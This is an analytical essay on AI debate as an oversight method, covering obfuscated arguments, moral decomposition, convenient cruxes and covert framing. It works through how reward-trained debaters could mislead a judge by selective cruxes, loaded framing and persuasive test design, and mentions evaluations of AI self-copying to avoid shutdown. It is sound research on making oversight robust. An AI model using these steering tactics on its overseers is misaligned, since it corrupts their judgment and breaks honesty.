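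A judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half complete. Small doubts add up over that many claims. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 20 steps, with independent doubts, should be only 82% sure (0.99²⁰) that all of them are right. With 100 steps, this falls to 37%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

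The doubts may not be independent, either. If 20 steps contain exactly one error and nobody knows where, each step is 95% likely to be right, but the argument is certainly wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore let debaters make their probabilities depend on earlier answers. The honest debater can say that one claim is 50% likely to be true, and that a second is certainly false if the first is true. This lets the honest debater state its beliefs accurately, but doesn't help the judge decide whether to accept them.

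Another proposal is to test whether a debater could know what it says it knows. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, describes how this might work for claims about a number's factors. The honest debater multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently says no, the honest debater can produce the factor. The test requires that the copy be unable to tell a planted problem from a real one, and for some problems nobody can efficiently plant a solution. In a moral debate, one could plant a factual question this way but not a moral one, because planting a question requires knowing its answer.

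### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a different approach, in which nobody has to find the error. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into parts, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
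2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and offers a set of subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these probabilities supplies an answer to each subclaim, and the rule combines them. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains and the estimator loses. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
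5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with larger payments each time.
6. In the last round, human judgment settles a narrow claim, and the payment depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that.

Suppose the prover says, correctly, that a computer program works, and the estimator gives this a 30% chance. The prover calls that too low and offers three subclaims that must all be true. If the estimator treats them as independent and gives each a 90% chance, the chance that all three are true is 73%, and the prover gains 0.43 on average, before any scaling. The estimator could avoid this by giving each subclaim only 67%, which keeps the chance that all three are true at 30%. But the prover then picks a subclaim it knows to be true, and gains 0.33 if a person can check it.

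Suppose the prover has given ten subclaims with one error that neither side can find. The estimator says that exactly one subclaim is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. It therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. If the prover says that 90% is too low for one subclaim, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always keep the prover's average gain close to zero, using not much more computation than the prover. The prover then does best by giving the correct answer in the first step.

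The guarantee for honest provers rests on two main assumptions. The prover must be able to answer all of its own subclaims, and the argument must be stable, meaning small errors in the parts can't change the conclusion much. Formally, if each part has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of error, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If 20 steps must all be right, ρ is 20, because a 1% chance of error in each could add up to 20%.

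A larger ρ makes training much harder. With three levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ⁴, which is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/160,000 when ρ is 20. The limit on the estimator's computation also grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, so each round must have few subclaims. The results hold on average over many questions, not for every debate. They are purely theoretical so far, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

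An honest prover that has only a long, delicate argument will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind and rejects both to be safe. Barnes and Christiano had wanted to tell them apart, so in that sense the problem remains unsolved. Making obfuscation a losing strategy is still useful, provided that most of the important questions have a more robust argument.

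The method has a more basic problem with moral questions. It takes the rule for combining subanswers as given, and assumes that the rule never reaches a wrong conclusion from correct subanswers. The method protects the judge from false subanswers but not from a faulty rule, and people who disagree about the dying patient often disagree about the rule.

### Adding up moral considerations

In practical moral arguments, people usually list the considerations for and against an act, give each a weight, and add up the weights to see which side is heavier. Philosophers have argued about this rule for decades, largely because of two cases James Rachels described in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own young cousin the same way, but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. Rachels thought Jones had behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that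 killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to the inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Rachels assumes that any factor that matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. That would follow if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions from each factor. But Kagan points out that another pair of cases might make killing seem far worse than letting die, and the same reasoning would then prove the opposite. He also asks why the contributions should be added rather than, say, multiplied. If two factors multiply, changing one makes no difference whenever the other is zero.

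Frances Kamm defends a similar idea, that a property can behave differently in different contexts. This is a form of holism, the view that the weight of a consideration depends on which others are present. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses a possible example from Derek Parfit, in which extra people come to exist whose lives are worth living but worse than other people's, and nobody else is affected. Parfit calls the resulting inequality a bad feature but denies that it makes the outcome worse. Dancy asks how both claims can be true.

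Some philosophers answer Rachels's bath cases without giving up addition. Scott Hill argues that the two cases also differ in that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, and Smith could not. Hill thinks someone who found the boy drowning and chose to kill him anyway would be worse than either. Warren Quinn argues that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns how much it takes to justify each, so the two can be equally bad when unjustified.

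In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends addition more generally. He likes cycling and music, but not both at once, because he also cares about being able to concentrate. The two seem to interact only because concentration was left off the list of factors. Whenever two factors seem to interact, Schwarz recommends looking for a missing one. He treats this as a constraint on how to think about value rather than a discovery about it, and acknowledges that some of the technical conditions it needs may fail.

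Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, uses an example that shows how the same values can look additive or not. Kant supposedly held that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Brown gives the four combinations these values:

| Person | Gets what they deserve? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | Yes | 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | No | 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | Yes | 2 |
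| Vicious and happy | No | 0 |

If the parts are virtue and happiness, addition fails, because happiness adds 2 for a virtuous person and subtracts 2 for a vicious one. If the parts are virtue and desert, addition works, with virtue worth 4 and getting what one deserves worth 2. Brown also proves that, whatever values whole situations have, one can define parts whose values add up to them. These parts may be unnatural, such as being either virtuous or unhappy, and Brown doubts that their values matter in practice. The claim that values add up therefore rules out very little, but adding up a particular list of parts can still be a mistake.

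### Harm, consent and trust

The debater who defends lying to the dying patient proposes adding three scores and letting the doctor lie if the total is positive. The numbers are invented: +6 for sparing the patient distress, −2 for losing some trust among other patients who hear of the lie, and a consent score that depends on what the patient said earlier. The consent score is +1 if the patient asked the doctor to hide bad news, 0 if the patient said nothing, and −3 if the patient asked to hear the truth.

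Suppose the judge thinks comfort counts fully only if the patient wanted it on these terms, half if the patient said nothing, and not at all if the patient asked for the truth.

| What the patient said | Simple sum | Sum when comfort depends on consent |
|---|---|---|
| "Hide bad news from me" | 6 + 1 − 2 = 5 | 6 + 1 − 2 = 5 |
| Nothing | 6 + 0 − 2 = 4 | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 |
| "Tell me the truth" | 6 − 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 − 3 − 2 = −5 |

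For the first two patients, the simple sum is an acceptable simplification, since it gives the judge's verdict. For the third, it is false, because it permits a lie the judge would forbid. Nobody has misjudged the distress, the patient's wishes or the loss of trust. Kamm would presumably say that the comfort has a different weight in this context. Schwarz could say that the list lacks a fourth item, comfort imposed against someone's wishes, worth −6. Both descriptions give −5, so a judge can find that the debater's list is wrong without settling the dispute about holism.

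A debater could also use Rachels's style of argument to remove a part from the decomposition. It might describe two patients who are each told a harmless fib about how a medicine tastes, only one of whom had asked for honesty. If the judge feels no difference between the two cases, the debater concludes that consent doesn't matter and the list needs only harm and trust. But consent could still matter a great deal when the lie is about dying. A debater could produce the other faults just as easily. It might use "consent" to mean a signature on a treatment form in one sentence and agreement to be deceived in the next, or count considerations instead of weighing them and declare that two out of three favour the lie.

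### When moral theories disagree

A utilitarian might object that the list counts consent separately. If ignoring someone's wishes matters only through its effects, the loss already belongs under harm or trust, and the debater has counted it twice. A Kantian might accept all three items but refuse to add them up, because no benefit could make up for deceiving a patient who asked for the truth. They would decompose the question differently, and nobody has an answer key that shows which decomposition is right. It may therefore seem that no decomposition of a moral question can be false.

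Some tidy decompositions are false under any moral theory. If "consent" changes its meaning halfway through, the argument fails for both utilitarians and Kantians, just as the argument about primes fails whatever "between" means. An argument also fails if the debater counts the patient's distress twice, once as suffering and again as loss of peace of mind. Cross-examination and meta-debate can expose these faults even when the correct moral answer is unknown.

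Other decompositions are false only relative to a moral view, and a debater can often repair them by naming the view. "The question is whether the lie does more good than harm" is false for a Kantian, because it presents one side's account of the question as the question itself. A Kantian and a consequentialist could both accept "If only consequences matter, the question is whether the lie does more good than harm." An experimenter could ask people who hold that view whether the debater has described it properly.

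A decomposition can also be false for a particular judge. Before the debate, the experimenter could ask the judge for verdicts on several complete cases, and afterwards check whether the debater's rule gives the same ones. A judge who had forbidden the lie to the third patient would learn that the simple sum doesn't express their view. The debater's choice of list wouldn't matter, since Brown's example shows that different lists can give the same results. However, a mismatch doesn't prove that the decomposition is faulty, because a good one may show the judge that an earlier verdict was a mistake. Barnes and colleagues met a milder version of this problem in physics. While preparing dishonest arguments, they sometimes found a reasonable case for another answer because the question was underspecified. They hoped that rewording the question would usually fix this, but rewording won't remove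 a disagreement between moral theories.

A reward for certainty would discourage the more careful version. Suppose the debater presents the simple sum as the whole question and moves the judge from 50% to 90% confidence that the doctor may lie. The entropy score gives that debater 0.531 bits. Another debater explains, more accurately, that the sum suits one moral theory and not another, and the judge moves only to 60%. That debater earns 0.029 bits, about one-eighteenth as much. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, but the human debates show that people can already make the kind of argument such a reward would favour.

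## Choosing the crux that suits the debater

A debater can be right about every part of a question and still direct the judge to the part that favors its side. Suppose the debater defending the doctor's lie says that the dispute depends on whether the dying patient has ever asked about their prognosis. The judge agrees that this matters. A nurse confirms that the patient has never asked, so the judge concludes that the patient would rather not know and that the doctor may lie. The debater knew that the patient had once told the nurse they would want the truth, but didn't mention it.

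Whether the patient has asked is a real crux, since the judge would have decided differently if the patient had. But it is also convenient for the debater, who nominated it to avoid a more important question. Nobody has yet trained debaters to find cruxes, so nobody has seen a trained debater do this. The prediction that they would comes mainly from working out how much reward different cruxes would earn. It also draws on forecasters' measurements of real cruxes and politicians' long habit of choosing convenient ones.

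### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality taught a method called double crux at its workshops before Duncan Sabien explained it publicly in an essay. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a claim B that they also disagree about and that could settle A for them. This means the person who believes A would give it up if B turned out to be false, and the other person would accept A if B turned out to be true. For example, A might be that schools should require uniforms, and B that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes.

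CFAR counts finding B as a success even before anyone checks whether B is true, because the two people now agree that A is true if B is true and false if B is false. To find B, they define their terms and choose a specific case. They list their cruxes separately, so that neither influences the other, and then compare lists. Finally, they imagine learning that B is true, and then that it is false, and notice whether they hesitate to accept what follows about A.

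CFAR lists four prerequisites: being ready to be wrong, curiosity, confidence that the question has a true answer, and good faith. Good faith means assuming that other people have reasons for their beliefs, and that you would believe much the same with their experiences. Good faith matters because people who argue to win have a reason to hide which beliefs their position depends on. *Double Crux*, Sabien's later version of the essay, describes someone hiding their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes time on the other ten. The description is based on experience teaching the method, which Sabien says had not yet been formally studied.

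It is harder to be confident that a moral question has a true answer. CFAR thinks there is one even to whether orange is a better colour than green, but many people would disagree. A member of CFAR's staff replied to the first essay with cases where double crux should work especially well, such as two founders deciding whether to focus on improving their product, or two housemates deciding whether to have music at a dinner party. The people in these cases want much the same thing and disagree about how to get it, while people who disagree about the dying patient may not want the same thing.

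### Paying one side for the crux

Part of double crux still works when a debater is rewarded for naming the crux. The judge can still ask whether B would change their own mind, without relying on the debater for the answer. But in double crux, each person reports their own beliefs, which they know better than anyone else does. A debater told to defend the lie may have no belief to report, and it won't change sides whatever the judge discovers. The crux it names is a crux only for the judge, who can't see which other cruxes the debater passed over.

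Sabien defends assuming good faith by analogy to a bag of marbles, 70% of which are black. Someone who predicts black every time is wrong 30% of the time, while someone who predicts white for a random 30% of the draws, to match the bag, is wrong 42% of the time. Similarly, if most people argue in good faith, you will misjudge fewer of them by assuming that everyone does. But this works only if your assumption doesn't change how people argue. If a judge trusts every crux that debaters nominate, training will make cruxes that suit the debater more common, just as it can with hollow explanations that feel clear. Sabien allows an exception where there is clear and specific evidence of bad faith. A reward that depends on the verdict is a good reason to check for bad faith, though it doesn't prove it.

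### What can be wrong with a crux

A debater might nominate a claim because it sounds relevant, even though it would change nobody's mind. People do this even without a reward. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week project run in 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events. The project brought together 11 people who thought AI might well cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought this very unlikely. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For 37 of these, the participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

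The answers to six of the 37 questions, including some that people often discuss, would not have changed the forecast of the median member of either group. One question was whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year until 2030. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 25% whether or not this happened, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10% either way. An experimenter can catch such questions by asking the judge how likely catastrophe would be under each outcome.

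A crux can also be real but convenient, like the question of whether the patient has asked. Choosing such a crux is harder to tell from honest conduct, because an honest advocate also mentions facts that help its side. The difference is in how the debater handles facts that don't help. An honest debater could argue that the patient's silence matters and add that the patient told a nurse something different. An honest debater could also nominate a favourable crux because it hasn't noticed a better one.

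Finally, a real crux can displace a deeper one. The debater might ask whether bad news shortens patients' lives, which the judge might care about and researchers could study. But the judge may also be unsure whether a patient has a claim to know what is happening to them, and a judge who accepted that claim might forbid the lie even if it gave the patient an extra week. That question may never come up once the debate turns to survival statistics. The change of subject may help the debater's side whatever the statistics show, so the debater doesn't need to know them.

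Politicians do this too. The political scientist William Riker called it heresthetic. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he distinguished it from rhetoric because a politician can win this way without changing anyone's opinion. In one of Riker's cases, Senator Warren Magnuson wanted to stop the US military from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the American north-west. Many senators didn't mind the shipment, so Magnuson argued that it would bypass the Senate's right to be consulted about a treaty with Japan. Senators who cared about that right then had a reason to vote with him whatever they thought about the gas. A single judge who cares about several things can respond the same way if they decide by whichever one the debate is about.

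The forecasting project shows that a deeper crux can be left out without any manipulation. Nearly all of its questions had to resolve by 2030 so that they could be checked. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups also differed in their general view of the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. No event before 2030 would settle which starting point is better, so the list couldn't include that disagreement.

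### What a convenient crux costs

Let crux A be the claim that the patient wants bad news kept from them, and crux B the claim that the patient has never asked about their prognosis. The judge starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is acceptable for the doctor to lie, and also gives each claim a probability of 0.5. The debater defending the lie knows that A is false and B is true.

| | A: wants bad news kept from them | B: has never asked |
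|---|---|---|
| Verdict if the claim is true | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Verdict if the claim is false | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected shift from 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| What the debater knows | False | True |
| Verdict once someone checks | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the clarification reward is the expected shift, the debater gets 0.1 less for naming B than for naming A, but the judge ends at 0.8 in favour of the lie instead of 0.1. Suppose the debater's reward is the expected shift plus w times the final probability for its side. It then gets 0.4 + 0.1w for naming A and 0.3 + 0.8w for naming B, so B gives the higher reward whenever w is greater than 1/7. A fairly small stake in the verdict is therefore enough to make the debater choose the less useful crux. That stake could come from an explicit reward for winning or from a habit the model learned in earlier training.

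These numbers are consistent only if the judge expects A and B to be both true or both false at least 70% of the time. That is reasonable, since patients who want bad news kept from them probably ask less often. At exactly 70%, the numbers imply that a judge who knew both facts about this patient would assign the lie a probability of 0.33, and that almost half of B's effect on the judge comes from what it suggests about A. The judge reaches 0.8 partly by inferring from the patient's silence that the patient doesn't want to know, which the debater knows is wrong.

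A judge who understood the debater's reward could draw conclusions from which crux the debater names. If A were true, the debater would earn more by naming A, whatever its stake in the verdict. So when it names B, the judge can infer that A is false. This only works if the judge has already thought of A and believes that the debater knows whether A is true.

### A debater with no side to defend

A debater rewarded only for the expected shift would name A, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. Removing its stake in the verdict therefore solves the problem in this example, but it doesn't guarantee good cruxes in general.

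If the debater gets its reward only when someone settles the crux, it will prefer cruxes that are easy to settle. Medical records may show whether the patient asked, but finding out what the patient wants is harder. If B has a 90% chance of being settled and A only 60%, B is worth 0.27 on average and A is worth 0.24. The question of whether patients have a claim to know is worth nothing, because nobody can settle it.

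Existing rules for scoring cruxes tend to reward factual ones. Dai and colleagues ask for cruxes that should resolve before the main question, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* favours falsifiable checks. In a moral debate, debaters trained under such rules would learn to look for the most factual part of the question, whether or not it was the most important.

A debater without a side may also prefer cruxes that look dramatic. If the judge's overall verdict is p, and a claim with probability q would move it to p₁ if true, the expected shift is 2q|p₁ − p|. Suppose the debater asks whether the patient will discover the lie tonight and die feeling betrayed, and a yes would take the verdict from 0.5 to 0.05. If the judge gives this a 2% chance, the expected shift is 0.018. If a vivid description persuades the judge that the chance is 30%, the expected shift rises to 0.27,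 which makes the crux fifteen times as valuable even though the debater has learned nothing about the patient.

Rosenberg and colleagues weighted each update by its likelihood, so that a question wouldn't score highly just because one possible answer was dramatic. They use "red flags" for events that would cause great alarm, however unlikely. One was a pair of AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.10% to 1.30% if this happened, but gave it only a 0.25% chance. For the median sceptic, learning whether it would happen was worth about 0.01% as much as knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

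The question with the highest value for the median sceptic, at 1.15%, was whether superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, would change their minds about AI risk. This may be worth watching, because people you trust usually have reasons for changing their minds, but the answer wouldn't tell you what those reasons were. A debater could find a similar crux for almost any moral question by asking what the person the judge trusts most would say after thinking about it for a month. The expected shift might be larger than for A or B, but the answer wouldn't help the judge understand the dispute.

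McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, offered people money for good cruxes. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk of human extinction from AI, and promised each of them $1,000 if the interview led to one of the most valuable questions. The interviews produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites.

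That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the money, because people on those websites weren't trying to write informative questions. It is also weak evidence about gaming, because the interviewees had few chances to try it. They each gave one interview, didn't know the exact formula, and wouldn't earn more if the eventual answer favoured their view. McCaslin and colleagues also asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, which limited dramatic but unlikely events. Even so, the most valuable question in the comparison was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual, which a rule against all alarming cruxes would have excluded.

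### Making both sides accept the crux

One remedy is to count a crux only if both debaters accept it, as double crux requires. This would stop the debater defending the lie from imposing B, but it would also stop its opponent from imposing A. If both know the facts, each will refuse any crux it expects to lose on, leaving only cruxes whose outcome neither can predict or that hardly matter.

Scientists face a similar problem in adversarial collaborations, where researchers with opposing theories design a study together. As *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* explains, they identify exactly where they disagree and agree in advance on what evidence would resolve it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from one such project, warns that looking for a test about which every theory makes a prediction can lead to a compromise on something peripheral. This can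 happen even when nobody is acting strategically.

The two groups in the forecasting project also had trouble finding a crux that mattered to both. The project paid participants by the hour, so they had no financial reason to refuse a good one. For example, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 6% if respected AI safety researchers changed their minds about the risk and 32% if they didn't, while the median sceptic's estimate was 0.10% either way. One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

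The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that this is to be expected, because two people with a very good shared crux would already disagree less, but an example in the same paper shows that this isn't always true. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They have an almost perfect double crux, but they will go on disagreeing until 2030.

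An agreed crux can be useful even if it doesn't end the dispute. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scientists surveyed described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scientist in the last group had learned when their own intuition holds and when their collaborator's does. A judge could learn something similar about the dying patient, but a reward based on changes in the verdict might not reflect that.

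### Writing the judge's answers down first

Before anyone settles a crux, the experimenter could also ask the judge how each outcome would affect the verdict. This rules out claims that would change nothing, and prevents a debater from saying afterwards that a minor fact was decisive. It doesn't stop the debater from choosing B, because the judge would honestly record 0.8 and 0.2.

It would help more if the judge listed their own cruxes before hearing the debaters, as people do in double crux. A judge who had written down "what does the patient want?" would notice that the debater had chosen a different crux. The experimenter could then require the debater to say why.

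The wording of the question to the judge also matters. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that "what would you think if this happened?" can mean either how much the event itself would change the risk or what you would conclude about everything else after learning that it had happened. Most of their participants seemed to answer in the second way. A judge who says 0.8 for B on that reading has included a guess about what the patient wants. Asking the judge about B together with each answer to A would reveal this, because the verdict for a patient who never asked but wants the truth would be only 0.33. The forecasting project didn't ask about such combinations, and their number grows quickly, reaching 32 with five yes-or-no cruxes.

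### Random choices and fees

If the debaters can't agree on a crux, they need another way to choose one. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in the physics debates, where someone had to choose the disputed claim for the next round. One solution was to choose at random between the two debaters' proposals.

If one debater proposes B, the other proposes A, and one is chosen at random, the judge ends at 0.8 half the time and at 0.1 the other half. These verdicts average 0.45, not far from the 0.33 a judge who knew both facts would reach, but neither is close to it. A random choice therefore limits how much either side can gain over many debates, but it doesn't make any one debate much better. It also gives the debaters no reason to propose the most useful crux. With only two candidates, it would be better to settle both.

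Barnes and Christiano also noticed that a dishonest debater can propose the same question every time it gets to choose, so that the debate never reaches anything simple enough to judge. They therefore added recursion payments, which make a debater give up a small part of its score to choose the next question. If neither debater is willing to do this, the debate ends. If only one is willing, it chooses, and if both are, the choice is random.

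A fee discourages pointless questions, but it may be a poor defence against convenient ones. Suppose a debater arguing for one side earns the final probability for that side. It gains 0.7 if the debate turns to B instead of A, so it would pay any fee up to 0.7. A debater that earns only the expected shift gains 0.1 by moving the debate from B to A. A fee of 0.2 would therefore deter the debater that wanted to clarify the question, but not the one arguing for a side. This is a reason not to rely on Barnes and Christiano's payment rule here, though it doesn't show that the rule fails at preventing loops, which is what they designed it to do.

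Convenient choices of crux might be easier to spot over many debates than in one. The experimenter could assign sides by tossing a coin and record which side each crux turns out to favour. If a well-calibrated judge thought 100 unrelated cruxes were each 50% likely to favour the debater that named them, about 50 should do so. If 80 did, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. This check only works for cruxes that someone can verify, and it wouldn't detect a debater that replaced moral questions with factual ones whose answers it didn't know.

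The experimenter could look for cruxes that the debaters missed by having an AI judge answer the question several times, listing the points on which its answers differ, and comparing that list with the debater's choice. When Reber and colleagues did this with forecasts, nine forecasts of a basketball game gave a median of 28 distinct cruxes, and a single forecast usually missed many of them. But their instructions asked for objective, verifiable facts, so the experimenter would have to rewrite them to find a question such as whether a patient has a claim to know.

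### People who don't know their cruxes, and views without any

All of these remedies except the audit and the comparison of repeated answers rely on the judge knowing what would change their mind. Sabien acknowledges that people can check a supposed crux and find that their main belief hasn't changed. Someone might support school dress codes because they think the codes reduce distraction, learn that they don't, and discover that they still support them for another reason they had never mentioned.

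A crux is easy to confuse with something that merely matters. Reber and colleagues give the example of forecasting whether an airline will go bankrupt. The airline's cash matters, but if every forecaster assumes the same amount, it doesn't explain why their forecasts differ. They may instead disagree about how much a rival's recent bankruptcy should change the forecast. Similarly, a judge asked about the dying patient might name the patient's distress, which everyone accepts, and overlook their own uncertainty about whether staying silent is as bad as lying.

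The experimenter could reward the debater for how far the verdict moves once someone settles the crux, instead of how far the judge predicted it would move. But an honest debater would then lose its reward when the judge mispredicted their own reaction. A debater could also learn to predict the judge's reactions better than the judge can, which would help it find both the judge's real cruxes and the facts that sway the judge for no good reason.

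Some views have no single crux. CFAR mentions people who have "something like eight co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support their view. Suppose a judge opposes the lie for eight independent reasons of this kind and is 90% sure of each. The chance that at least five are true is 99.5%. If one turns out to be false, the chance falls only to 97.4%, so none of the eight would score well as a crux. But if four turn out to be false, the remaining four are too few to support the view.

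Many people's moral views may be like this. Someone might oppose the lie because of the patient's wishes, the family's trust, the doctor's character, the chance of discovery and several other things, without thinking any of them decisive. CFAR advises people in this position to say so and carry on. A debater rewarded for naming a crux would earn nothing by saying so. It would do better to pick one of the eight reasons and claim that the whole dispute depends on it. If that reason then failed, the judge might abandon a view that the other seven reasons still supported.

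The experimenter could let debaters nominate a group of reasons and ask the judge how the verdict would change if several of them failed together. Debaters should also be able to earn a reward for showing that there is no single crux. That reward would need its own check, because a debater could easily say "it depends on many things" about any moral question. The judge could test the claim by imagining each reason removed in turn and recording whether the verdict changed.

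## Neutral-looking framing that steers the verdict

A summary that seems to take no side is harder for the judge to object to than a convenient crux, because a debater who nominates a crux openly says which claim it thinks matters, and the judge can disagree. Suppose the doctor plans to say nothing about the dying patient's prognosis, and to change the subject if it comes up. A debater could frame the issue either as whether the doctor may lie to the patient or as whether the doctor may keep a protective silence. Both phrases describe the same plan, but the judge will probably be more lenient after reading the second.

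A debater covertly steers the verdict when it sways the judge by presenting the question in a way that only seems neutral. An open advocate who calls the plan a lie isn't doing this, because the judge expects loaded words from that side. A debater whose summary changes the verdict by correcting a mistake isn't doing it either. Covert steering can be unintentional, since a debater may sincerely think that "protective silence" is the right name for the plan.

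Researchers have measured framing effects in people and in language models, and they have seen models shift readers' opinions without being instructed to persuade. Nobody has shown that a clarification reward teaches debaters to do this. The claim that it does is an inference from the behavior it rewards.

### Words, facts and defaults

Rewording doesn't change the facts, so a judge who notices the phrase "protective silence" can translate it back into "the doctor won't mention the prognosis" and reconsider.

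A debater can steer the verdict by choosing which true facts to stress, and this is hard to correct. In summarizing a debate about whether doctors should tell patients they are dying, a debater could mention that patients often sleep badly after hearing bad news, and leave out that patients who don't know they are dying can't say goodbye. A judge who checks the summary will find nothing false in it.

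The debater can also choose the order of the considerations or the default answer. Suppose the judge is 55% confident that a doctor's silence is acceptable, and wants to be 70% confident before departing from the summary's default. The judge will let the doctor stay silent if the debater frames the question as whether there is a strong enough reason to speak, but will tell the doctor to speak if the debater frames it as whether there is a strong enough reason to stay silent.

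Some of these choices may have much more effect than others. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), replacing words in liberal headlines with synonyms had no detectable effect on conservative readers, but reframing the issue made them rate the headlines as less biased and more trustworthy. Single words may therefore matter less than they seem to. However, "lie" is a stronger word than most, and these readers were rating headlines rather than deciding a moral question.

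A debater without a side can still gain from a slanted description. Suppose the judge starts at 50% and three descriptions of the doctor's plan have the effects below. The numbers are invented, and the reward is the fall in entropy.

| Description | Judge's confidence that the plan is acceptable | Reward in bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Not mentioning the prognosis" | 55% | 0.007 |
| "Lying to the patient" | 30% | 0.119 |
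| "Keeping a protective silence" | 75% | 0.189 |

The plainest description earns the debater almost no reward because it leaves the judge undecided. The debater earns the most by using the loaded phrase that the judge reacts to most strongly, regardless of which side it helps.

### The prosecutor's honest test

Selecting true information can steer even a judge who reasons perfectly and knows that the party selecting it wants a particular verdict. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full result.

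Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect test would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones test positive. A positive result therefore means an even chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100.

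Nobody has lied, and the judge knows why the prosecutor chose this test. Yet the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone without a test.

The judge's uncertainty still falls on average. At a probability of 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits. A negative result lowers it to zero and a positive result raises it to 1 bit, so the expected entropy after the test is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 bits. A reward for reducing uncertainty would give the prosecutor an average of 0.28 bits. Knowing who was really guilty and rewarding gains in the log-probability of the correct answer wouldn't prevent this, because the judge is well calibrated and that gain also averages 0.28 bits.

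However, a perfect test would earn the full 0.88 bits, so a prosecutor who cared only about this reward would choose the perfect test. Suppose the prosecutor also gains w bits for each conviction. The slanted test is then worth 0.28 + 0.6w and the perfect one 0.88 + 0.3w, so the slanted test is better only if w is greater than 2. The uncertainty reward therefore still rewards the slanted test, but the prosecutor would choose that test only if they had a large stake in the verdict or no access to a better test.

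The same numbers could apply to the dying patient. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient would rather not know, and will allow the silence if that chance reaches 50%. A debater defending the silence suggests asking the family whether the patient has ever seemed reluctant to discuss the illness. If the answer is yes for every patient who would rather not know and for three in seven of the others, a yes raises the chance to 50%. The judge will then allow the silence for 60% of such patients, twice as many as want it.

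This result depends on the prosecutor committing to a test before seeing the outcome, and then reporting that outcome without distortion. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it holds even if the prosecutor can withhold results, as long as the judge knows which test the prosecutor ran and can verify whatever the prosecutor reports. A debater who already knows the facts and chooses which ones to present has made no such commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game, so a debater without it could not steer a fully rational judge any further. This limit does not apply to a judge who takes a summary at face value.

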